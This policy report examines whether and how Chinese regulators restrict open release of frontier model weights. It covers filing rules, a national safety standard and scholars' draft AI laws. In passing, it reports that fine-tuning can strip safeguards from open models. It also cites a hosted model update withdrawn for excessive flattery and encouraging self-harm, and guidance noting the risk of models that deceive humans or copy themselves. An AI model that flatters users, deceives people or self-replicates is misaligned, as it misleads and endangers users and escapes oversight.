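# China's restrictions on the open release of frontier AI models: status and outlook through 2027

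## Open weights, Chinese regulators and degrees of restriction

A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers, and they store what it has learned. The leading US companies mostly keep their best models' weights on their own servers and sell access, while the leading Chinese companies mostly publish theirs online for anyone to download. China developed its rules on generative AI around services offered to the public, so they are awkward to apply to files that anyone can copy. Whether Beijing restricts such downloads for the most capable models, now or by the end of 2027, depends on which official body acts, what legal instrument it uses, and how much discretion it leaves the developer.

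### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Open weights are a model's learned parameters, published for download so that others can run and modify the model outside the developer's control. Publishing them is called an open release. Chinese documents usually call it "open source" (开源), although *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many such releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Most uses don't require rebuilding it, because the weights are enough to run the model, train it further on new material (fine-tuning) and share the result.

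With hosted access, the provider keeps the weights, and users send requests through an app, a website or a programming interface (API). The provider can check users' identities, watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts. Many Chinese developers offer both hosted access and open weights. DeepSeek, for example, runs a chatbot on its own servers and also publishes weights. A limit on open release would therefore not by itself take such a developer's model off the market.

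A developer cannot take back an open release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the old version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can delete its own page, which makes a model harder to find, but copies on other people's machines keep working. Licence terms help little. Özcan and her co-authors cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a licence that forbade it.

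Users can remove safeguards for much the same reason. Some safeguards are filters outside the model that screen questions and answers, and a user who runs the model can leave them out. Others are refusals that training has built into the weights, and further training can remove them. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open text models already exist in versions fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard and that a developer can only hope to make the work onerous. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, cites research in which harmless, commonly used training data had this effect.

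A more robust defence may be to keep dangerous material out of the training data, since users can't extract information that a model never learned. So far, filtering has sharply reduced some models' knowledge of biological threats, but one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss did not work.

How much this matters depends on the model. Frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their time, are very large. The biggest Chinese open model of the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, according to the business news site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). At one byte per parameter, its file is about 2.8 terabytes, far too large to run on a home computer. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But such groups are also the most able to do serious harm, and the *International AI Safety Report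 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may use open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

A government can order a hosted service to change its filters at any time, but an order to the developer of an open-weight model has its full effect only before the weights are uploaded. China's labelling rules illustrate the difficulty. The 2022 regulation on "deep synthesis", which *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes as a response to deepfakes, requires providers to label synthetic content. A company can add these labels on its own servers, but a person running the model at home can remove them.

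### How open release became the norm in China

In 2023 many Chinese labs were still building on Llama, the open model family of the US company Meta. That changed with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that a Hangzhou start-up published on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) describes what followed. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April under a similarly permissive licence. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of the strongest Chinese advocates of closed models, published Ernie 4.5 openly in June. In July Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 and Z.ai released GLM-4.5. By December more than a dozen Chinese organisations were releasing powerful models openly, and 22 Chinese releases ranked above the best open US model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare and rate answers.

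*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them. Chinese models overtook US ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025 and led by 1.15 billion to 723 million in March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for about four fifths of the Chinese total. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives of the tracked models were built on Chinese models. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a think-tank study of models published by South Korean accounts. The study found that 49.3% of those published between January and August 2026 were built on Chinese models, up from 1.2% in 2023.

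Download counts are a poor guide to frontier models, however. A firm can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while an automated test may download a tiny model every night. Totals also vary by source. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) cites a Hugging Face figure of more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, over three times the monthly rate that Lambert and Brand measured in February. Growth may explain part of the gap, and a wider selection of models the rest. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those under one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those over 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's report on the platform's summer survey. A rule confined to frontier models would therefore leave nearly all downloads unaffected. But its effect would be larger than that 1%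 suggests, because developers use large models to train small ones, as DeepSeek did with R1.

Usage figures are more direct evidence about the models at issue. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled 34.25 trillion tokens (fragments of text) on OpenRouter in the week of 3 August 2026, while US models handled 9.17 trillion. These figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market because they exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

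Price explains much of the appeal. *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), on the news portal 凤凰网, reports that in Hugging Face's autumn survey the leading open models reached scores similar to those of closed models two to five months later. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 each solved 69% of tasks, against 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the top model. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 a task and Fable 5 $13.41. The gap was far wider on a test of scientific work, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63%. The term "frontier" thus fits the best Chinese open models in some fields but overstates their ability in others.

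Chinese developers have several reasons to give away models that are expensive to make. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and a developer who starts with Qwen may end up renting Alibaba's servers. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business and work with clients who run the models on other infrastructure; by March 2025, at least 72 local governments in China had reportedly installed versions of DeepSeek's models. Open release also improves a lab's reputation among researchers, and once several rivals publish good models for free, a company has trouble charging for a similar closed one. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which brings further adoption. But Meinhardt and colleagues found it uncertain whether these strategies would be profitable in the long run, and a company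 that loses confidence in them can close its next model without state pressure.

The Chinese state has so far encouraged open release. Its 2017 AI development plan supported open source, and its diplomats present open models as a contrast to US export controls. DeepSeek seems to have risen with little or no direct state support. At the end of 2025, Meinhardt et al. saw no sign of a policy shift, but thought a major AI accident or a national security threat could quickly cause one.

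### Who could restrict a release

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and generative AI services. It runs the algorithm registry, where providers of services that can sway public opinion must file information about their systems and a security self-assessment. In 2023, Sheehan called the CAC the clear leader in Chinese AI governance but expected its position to weaken as regulation moved beyond online content. That matters for open weights because the concern about a frontier model is less the content it produces for Chinese users than what people abroad or criminals at home can do with it.

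The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers technology exports. Under the Foreign Trade Law and its implementing regulations, a technology may be freely exportable, restricted (the exporter needs a licence) or prohibited. The Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which MOFCOM issues jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), lists the restricted and prohibited technologies. MOST's other powers apply earlier, to research funding and research ethics. Of these bodies, MOFCOM has the most direct means of stopping a frontier model from leaving the country, if posting weights on a public website counts as an export.

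Two other bodies have no obvious power to forbid a developer from uploading model weights, but they have leverage over its business. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses telecommunications businesses, steers industrial standards and has co-signed several of the CAC's rules. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, shapes investment in computing infrastructure and houses the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. A developer that needs a data centre or a foreign investor therefore has good reason to listen to them.

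### How much force each instrument has

Chinese authorities can act through instruments of very different weight. The table runs from the strongest in law to the weakest.

| Instrument | Issued by | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Foreign Trade Law | Binding; can create bans and licences |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, the cabinet | Regulations on technology import and export | Binding; can create licences where no statute covers the matter |
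| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies, often jointly | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | Binding within the limits of higher law; cannot create a new licence |
| Catalogue | MOFCOM and MOST | Export catalogue | Binding through the statute and regulations behind it |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies, such as the cybersecurity committee TC260 | Security requirements for generative AI | Mandatory or recommended |
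| Non-binding framework | TC260 and others | AI Safety Governance Framework | Advice |
| Informal instruction | Any official with influence over the company | A meeting or a telephone call | None in law |

An instrument's formal rank does not always match its practical effect. A recommended standard, for example, becomes nearly compulsory once a regulator uses it as a checklist. The catalogue is formally a ministerial list, but a new entry can impose a licence requirement overnight because higher law has already created the licence. The CAC cannot create a licence for open release through its own rules, because China's Administrative Licensing Law bars departmental rules from creating licences. Such a licence would need a statute, an administrative regulation or an existing scheme such as export control. The catalogue is therefore the natural place to look for a hard restriction, which gives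 weight to Announcement No. 48, the October 2026 notice that proposed adding AI technologies to the catalogue and required registration before export.

Informal instruction is the hardest restriction to classify. It has no legal force and leaves no published text, but it can work faster than anything else in the table. Meinhardt and colleagues mention reports that some DeepSeek executives faced travel restrictions, and recall the campaign against Chinese technology platforms that began in late 2020. A company that remembers this history may comply without a formal rule. Evidence is limited because outsiders usually learn of such instructions from unnamed sources, if at all.

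### A scale of restriction

"Restriction" can mean anything from a form to a prohibition. Five steps cover the range, in order of how much power the state has to stop a release:

1. **No rule.** The developer may publish when it likes and need tell nobody.
2. **Notification or registration.** The developer must inform an authority or enter the model in a register, but officials have no general power to refuse.
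3. **Automatic licence.** The developer needs a licence, which officials mean to grant almost as soon as it asks, without case-by-case review.
4. **Discretionary licence.** Officials examine each release and may refuse it, delay it or attach conditions.
5. **Ban.** The developer may not publish the weights at all.

The steps are ordered by how much discretion officials have, not by how much they inconvenience companies. A registration that takes three months may delay a company more than a licence granted the same afternoon. An authority that runs an automatic licence already has the forms, staff and legal basis for a discretionary one, so it can tighten the rules with little notice. A discretionary licence that nobody ever receives is effectively a ban. A duty to test a model before release counts as registration if the developer only has to file the results, and as discretionary licensing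 if an official can reject them.

Any step can apply to all models or only to those above a capability threshold. Regulators can set the threshold by measured ability, such as skill at finding software flaws, or by a proxy such as parameter count, position in a ranking or training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP). Proxies are easier to check but less reliable, because a small, well-trained model can outperform a larger one. A registration duty for every model and a ban above a very high threshold are both restrictions, but they differ greatly in severity and in how many models they cover.

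A company may also choose to withhold weights to protect revenue or because it judges the model too dangerous to publish. Baidu did so for years for commercial reasons. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers set more cautious triggers for open models than for hosted ones, and a lab that kept a model closed on this advice would still be making its own decision. The public can't download the model either way, but withholding it is a government restriction only if officials told the company to hold back. A press release about safety or business strategy would read much the same in both cases.

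## The 2023 rules on generative AI services

China's main binding rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The CAC and six other agencies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. On the most natural reading, a developer does not have to file anything under them before publishing a model's weights. They govern services offered to the Chinese public, such as chatbots, image generators and APIs, whether or not the underlying model is open. But no article mentions open source, a gap that later draft AI laws address, so this reading depends on a few definitions and on how officials have applied them.

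### Who counts as a provider

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply only to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China (Article 2, English translation in the AGORA database of AI laws). Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public there. A lab can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing.

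Article 22 classes models as "generative AI technology" and defines a provider as a person or organisation that uses the technology to provide a service, including through an API. Weights posted for download fit the description of technology much better than that of a service, because they generate no content until someone runs them.

The exemption is harder to apply to a company that both publishes weights and runs a service. DeepSeek, for example, is plainly a provider for its chatbot, but it is less clear whether it keeps the exemption for a second model that it only publishes. The exemption depends on whether the organisation has provided services to the public, without specifying which model, so a strict official could deny it to the company. It is more sensible to judge each service separately, which is also how companies file.

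### What changed between the draft and the final text

The CAC's draft of April 2023 was considerably stricter. Cai (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, a law firm's comparison, sets the two versions side by side. These are the changes that bear most on model developers:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the mainland public | Using the technology to serve the mainland public, with an exemption for research and internal use |
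| Assessment and filing | Every public service, before launch | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Provider must be able to guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Illegal output | Filter it, and retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report; no retraining deadline |
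| Users' real identities | Required | No such clause |
| Fines where other laws set no penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None; warnings, correction orders or suspension |

The newsletter Pekingnology notes that the exemption was entirely new and sees it as an opening for businesses that do not serve the public. Open-weight developers benefited too. The draft covered "developing" generative AI products, although only in connection with a public service, so a cautious lab might have filed before any release. The three-month rule would have been unworkable for copies that users had already downloaded.

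*Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023) attributes the substantial revisions to the draft to public feedback. Cai reads the final version as a sign that the state wanted to encourage the industry. Neither the draft nor the final text set a capability threshold.

### Duties that assume control of the model

When training a model, a provider must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information (Article 7). Article 8 requires clear rules for the workers who label training data by hand. Article 19 requires the provider to explain to inspectors, on request, where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how its algorithms work.

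The content duties are heavier. Article 4 requires adherence to "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, promotes terrorism or spreads harmful falsehoods, among much else. Article 9 makes the provider responsible for output as if it had produced it. Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The provider must also warn users who break the law, limit the functions they can use or cut them off, and it must keep records.

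A lab that has only published weights could not carry out most of these duties, so the drafters probably did not have such a lab in mind. However, Article 7 affects open models indirectly, because a lab that runs a chatbot on the same model it publishes must train that model under the Measures.

### How a company files

Article 17 imposes two further duties, a security assessment and an algorithm filing, on services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". 李 and 徐's *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题* traces this phrase to older internet rules. Those rules cover forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and similar services, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or can mobilise people for a particular activity, regardless of how capable the software is.

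In practice, companies face two filings. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm filing with the central CAC and a separate generative AI filing with its provincial office. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through both in 2024. The lawyers considered the algorithm filing largely a formality and the generative AI filing much harder. The generative AI filing applied to public-facing products generally, and perhaps even to some meant only for business customers.

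A municipal guide, the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lays out the harder filing in six steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial CAC office and receives the filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, which include a security assessment report, user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and set of test questions.
3. It assesses the model internally and creates test accounts, some with its extra content filters switched on and some without.
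4. It hands the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office checks the papers and tests the model. If either falls short, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and applies again. Otherwise the office passes the case to Beijing.
6. The central CAC repeats the document review, conducts a technical review, and either issues a filing number or sends the company back to file again.

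An app that directly calls a model already on file takes a lighter route, called registration (登记), which needs no security assessment report.

Scholars disagree about whether the full filing is in effect a licence. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that lawyers have seen many firms merely register their assessments with local offices. But Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan, since it lets officials test a model before launch and send it back for changes. So although Article 23 leaves formal permits to higher law, China already has something close to a discretionary licence for public chatbots, but it doesn't cover uploading model weights.

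The number of filings has grown quickly. Bit Wise reported 190 filed models in August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 services by the end of 2025, alongside 435 registered apps. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) listed 1,245 services and 955 apps as of 31 October 2026 in its latest count, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Services therefore grew by 497 in ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. A lawyer told Bit Wise that outright failure is not really possible, because a company adjusts its model and tries again, sometimes for a long time.

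### What the security standard tests

Companies and officials work from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but it is designed to support filing. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and DeepSeek helped to draft it.

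The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: eight kinds of politically or socially forbidden content, nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions whose answers people check and at least 1,000 whose answers software checks. At least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk.

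A second test measures refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate questions, which cover subjects including China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The 5% limit discourages the simplest way to pass the first test, which is to refuse everything sensitive. Companies also may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of the material sampled from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

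The 90% test applies to a model's raw output, before any external filtering, so a company has to train much of the required behaviour into the model itself. If the company publishes the same weights, the open model keeps that behaviour until someone fine-tunes it away. Chinese content rules can therefore shape an open model even if no official has reviewed it for open release. However, the standard does not require a company to publish the version it filed.

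The standard's requirements for data, models and safety measures set no threshold for training compute and include no tests for the abilities that worry people about frontier models, such as finding software flaws or helping design a pathogen. Some dangerous answers would fall under headings such as endangering national security, but assessors sample text for forbidden content, so a very powerful model can pass where a weak one fails.

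An earlier TC260 document, available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), went slightly further. It told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive humans or copy themselves, and to possible uses in malware and in biological or chemical weapons, but it attached no test or limit to this advice.

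Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* infers from the rules that Beijing's top priority is controlling information and that other risks carry lighter duties before launch. The standard supports this inference, since its question bank must include at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk but only 20 for each of the others.

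### Labels, the Cybersecurity Law and enforcement

Article 12 of the Measures refers providers to the deep synthesis regulation on labelling images, video and similar content. The CAC and three other agencies added detail in the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025. Services must add visible labels in specified cases and hidden ones in a file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden labels and flag material that appears to be synthetic. These checks place no condition on publishing a model, but they partly make up for users removing the labelling from open models, since a platform can still flag an unlabelled video if it detects signs of generation.

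The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first version to address AI. Its Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improve ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It imposes no specific duty on developers and creates no licensing requirement, but a ministry could cite it when writing stricter rules. The amendment's changes to penalties have a more immediate effect. Article 21 of the Measures relies on the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes for most punishments, and the amended law raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for the most serious failures to stop banned content.

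Enforcement in 2026 has focused on apps and content. In July the CAC reported on the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI applications, part of its long-running "Qinglang" (clear and bright) internet clean-ups. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. The number of products is more than ten times the number of services on file, so the campaign clearly reached far beyond the large developers.

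The newsletter China Policy reports that Qinglang enforcement campaigns now extend to open-source communities, whose hosts face penalties if they fail to verify users' identities, maintain emergency procedures or promptly remove problematic models and datasets. The newsletter does not name any host that officials have punished or define "problematic", so the practical effect is uncertain. As described, the duty falls on the host and applies after publication. It could require ModelScope, a Chinese repository with around 170,000 models, to remove a model, but copies on foreign sites would remain.

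### One model, three users

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou posts the weights of a new frontier model on Hugging Face. A company in Shenzhen uses them to build a chatbot for the Chinese public, and a firm in Berlin runs them for customers in Europe.

**The laboratory** probably has nothing to file, since it has published technology without offering a service to the mainland public. If it also opens a chatbot or public API in China, it must file that service, but the upload does not create this duty. The main doubt comes from the deep synthesis regulation. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that the regulation covers "technical supporters" as well as service providers, and that both must complete the algorithm filing if the service can influence opinion. Baidu filed its Ernie model once as a provider, for its consumer app, and once as a technical supporter, for business clients.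 Baidu has contracts with those clients, while the Hangzhou lab may not know that the Shenzhen company exists. Calling the lab a technical supporter would therefore stretch the term, though no provision rules it out. Even if the lab counted as one, it would have to complete only the algorithm filing, which Bit Wise's lawyers regarded as a formality.

Since DeepSeek-R1, people have predicted that Chinese labs would be forced to switch to closed models, but "the open releases have kept coming" (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*).

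The Shenzhen company is a provider and must file before launch. It cannot pass this duty back to the lab by arguing that the lab trained the model. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* describes a copyright case in which the Hangzhou Internet Court took a similar view. The court found that a platform that had adapted an open-source image model and served end users was a generative AI service provider, with a provider's duty of care.

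It is less certain whether the company needs a full filing or only registration. The CAC offers registration to apps that directly call a filed model "through an API or other means". If the Shenzhen company used the lab's own filed API, registration would be enough. Running downloaded weights on its own servers might conceivably count as "other means", but the company would then control the filters and could alter the model, so officials have good reason to want a full filing. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a vendor's guide for foreign companies, lists fine-tuned and independently deployed models among those that need a full filing. Once running, the chatbot must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

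TC260's 2024 document required anyone building on a third party's foundation model to use one that was on file. That would have put indirect pressure on labs to file their open models, because Chinese companies could not otherwise have built public services on them. The requirements of the 2025 standard no longer include this rule, but institutions still ask about filing. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for AI projects on campus, covers whether the underlying model is open source, whether it is Chinese or foreign, and whether it is on file, with the number and date. An unfiled model may therefore still be harder to use in China than the standard suggests.

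As long as the Berlin firm serves only customers abroad, it doesn't have to file anything in China, the Hangzhou lab doesn't have to file on its behalf, and the Measures give the CAC no way to stop the firm. If the firm offered its service to people in mainland China without meeting Chinese rules, Article 20 would direct the CAC to have other bodies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking access. Trade law determines whether posting the weights on a foreign site was an export.

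The answers would be the same if the model were ten times as capable. The Shenzhen company would have to file even a chatbot built on a tiny, weak model, while the lab could publish a model expert at breaking into computer systems without filing under the Measures. Articles 3 and 16 call for regulation "by type and grade", which leaves room for stricter treatment of powerful models, but so far the CAC has mostly distinguished between kinds of service. In its latest notice, it singles out three services that run on mobile phones and one that imitates human companionship.

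This approach also covers phone services whose models run outside a company's servers. The 2025 standard requires a service that runs on the user's own device to be activated through official channels, to screen its output on the device with keyword lists, and to receive security updates whenever the device is online. These requirements depend on a company operating the service, and no company does so when someone downloads only a model's weights and runs them with other software.

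## Draft AI laws and their treatment of open source

China has no general AI statute. Passing one would be the most direct way to settle the legal status of open weights, which the Interim Measures never mention. A statute could create a licensing requirement, which the CAC's own rules cannot do, or it could exempt open source. Officials have announced an AI law on and off since 2023, but the drafts in public circulation are scholars' proposals with no legal force. One would require labs to get a permit before developing a listed model, while another would exempt free and open-source AI from the law entirely.

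### The bill in the state's work plans

Each year the State Council publishes a plan of the bills it is preparing for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The plans for 2023 and 2024 included an AI law. The bill was only a preparatory item, according to Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, and the 2025 plan left it out. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a law firm's note, had taken the 2024 entry to mean that the committee would review the bill that year. It added that the draft was not public.

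Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the scholars' drafts, denied that the project had stalled. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, summarises two essays in which she argued that legislative plans are not fixed and that the new wording pointed to changes across many laws, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law. The AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law fits her description.

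The dispute continued in 2026. Legal scholars published a wave of work on a possible AI law that spring, but AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) cites two April articles in state media arguing that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic statute would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. A commentary from Fudan University makes a similar case and points to the EU, which moved to relax some of its rules in 2025. By July, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, was calling for faster work on the AI law, according to a headline in Merits & Tree's monthly digest.

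*China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an AiSeek news summary that draws partly on Bloomberg, reports government plans described in early November by a planning agency official surnamed Wang. The plans include laws on data, computing power and algorithms, regulation of important AI applications, ethical guidance, and safety standards for the full life cycle of AI systems. Wang also promised regular reviews and updates when rules become outdated. The summary gives no text or timetable and mentions no rule on open weights.

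The reference to the full life cycle could still be important because standards that start at development, unlike the Interim Measures, could apply to a lab that only uploads weights, even before the upload. AiSeek names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as likely to fall under the rules, and all three publish weights. But a standard can't by itself create a licensing requirement, and it is unclear from Wang's remarks whether the planned laws would.

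### What the scholars propose

A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, has written three versions of the Model AI Law. The group has some access to the people who would draft the real bill. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that the drafters of version 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation. Zhang Linghan's rival group published its Scholars' Draft in March 2024. One of that group's seven members works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Scholars at Nanjing University added a much shorter "basic law" in April 2026.

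| Draft | Relief for open source | Stricter class | What puts a model in it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Law 1.0 (August 2023) | None | Negative list | Importance to the economy and society; potential harm | Permit before development or provision |
| Model AI Law 2.0 and 3.0 (April 2024, March 2025) | Reduced or no liability, on conditions | Negative list | Level of risk | Permit |
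| Scholars' Draft (March 2024) | Law does not apply to "free and open-source AI" | Critical AI | For foundation models: compute, parameters and scale of use | Registration, yearly assessment, inspections |
| Nanjing draft (April 2026) | None reported | High-risk activities | Field of use, or capabilities that may cause systemic risk | Separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users |

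Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that neither the Model AI Law nor the Scholars' Draft has legal effect, and nor does the Nanjing text. They are best read as options from which officials may choose. The set of options is still growing. The archive page of AI Safety in China (2026) lists "expert draft AI Laws" among the subjects of its 15 October issue, though it gives none of their terms.

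### The Model AI Law: permits first, relief later

A negative list names the activities that need permission. Everything else needs only a filing. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes this system as a simpler version of the EU's grading by risk. In version 1.0, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a national AI office would compile the list by weighing a technology's importance to the economy and society against the harm that could follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or illegally acquired it (Article 23). The criterion of illegal acquisition suits weights kept on a company's own server better than openly released weights, which could lead to the same harm without being stolen.

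The permit would cover research and development as well as provision, so a lab would have to apply before starting work on a listed model. Article 25 requires the applicant to be a Chinese legal person with a Chinese citizen in charge, and to have specialist safety staff, an ethics review system, emergency plans and "safe and controllable" technical safeguards. Officials would have 10 working days for a first check, then 45 days to decide, extendable by 10 days. The lab would have to apply again whenever a technical improvement changed the risk, so companies that release a new model every few months might have to apply for each major version. The penalty for working without a permit could reach 4% of the previous year's revenue.

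This is a discretionary licence, one step short of a ban. A separate clause would require a security review of any AI activity that might affect national security, and the review's decision would be final.

Article 43 adds duties for all developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build. They would have to manage security risks, publish a yearly social responsibility report, set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, and take measures such as cutting off service to developers or providers who seriously break the law. Version 1.0 does not define foundation models or set a minimum size for them. It also does not exempt open source, which it mentions only in a promise to support open-source platforms and communities.

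Version 2.0 added provisions on open-source communities and guidelines for companies, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). More importantly, it added relief from liability, which version 3.0 keeps as Article 83. A person who provides "certain code modules" free and as open source is not liable if they clearly disclose the modules' functions and risks. A person who provides AI on the same basis may have their liability reduced or waived if they can show that they run a compliance system that meets national standards and have taken suitable safety measures. Model weights are hardly code modules, so a lab that published a model would probably have to meet the second, stricter test.

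Version 3.0 also defines open-source AI as a system released to the public under an open-source licence, with accessible weights. To meet the definition, the developer must also disclose training data, descriptions of the model's parameters or safety documents "appropriately", depending on the technology. Most Chinese open-weight releases could probably qualify, since the definition doesn't require the full training data. Version 3.0 defines foundation models by training compute and leaves the threshold to a national AI regulator, which would publish and regularly update it, so parliament would not have to amend the law each time training runs grew.

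Other articles make open release more attractive. Developers of open foundation models could train on lawfully obtained copyrighted works without permission or payment unless the owner objected, and they would benefit from public procurement and tax breaks. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, combines these incentives with a licensing regime still based on the negative list. AI Safety in China found that the new version kept licensing for high-risk applications and changed little on safety apart from protecting whistleblowers.

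### The Scholars' Draft: a wide exemption

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2024) goes much further. Despite its title, it is a proposal "for suggestions from scholars". Article 95 excludes personal and family use, scientific research, and "free and open-source AI" from the law. It does not define open source, require any test or documentation, or set a capability limit.

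The draft also creates a class of "critical AI". This class covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a significant effect on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models that are big enough, judged by training compute, number of parameters and how widely people use them. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for these three criteria and do not explain whether a model must meet all of them or only one.

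Developers and providers of critical AI would need a security management unit, a named person in charge, an emergency plan and a way to warn users about risks. They would have to assess those risks at least once a year and report to the authorities. Providers would have to register within seven working days of learning that officials had classed them as critical. Officials could inspect and test critical products at random, propose improvements and commission outside audits. Serious violations of the law could bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover, and an order to stop operating.

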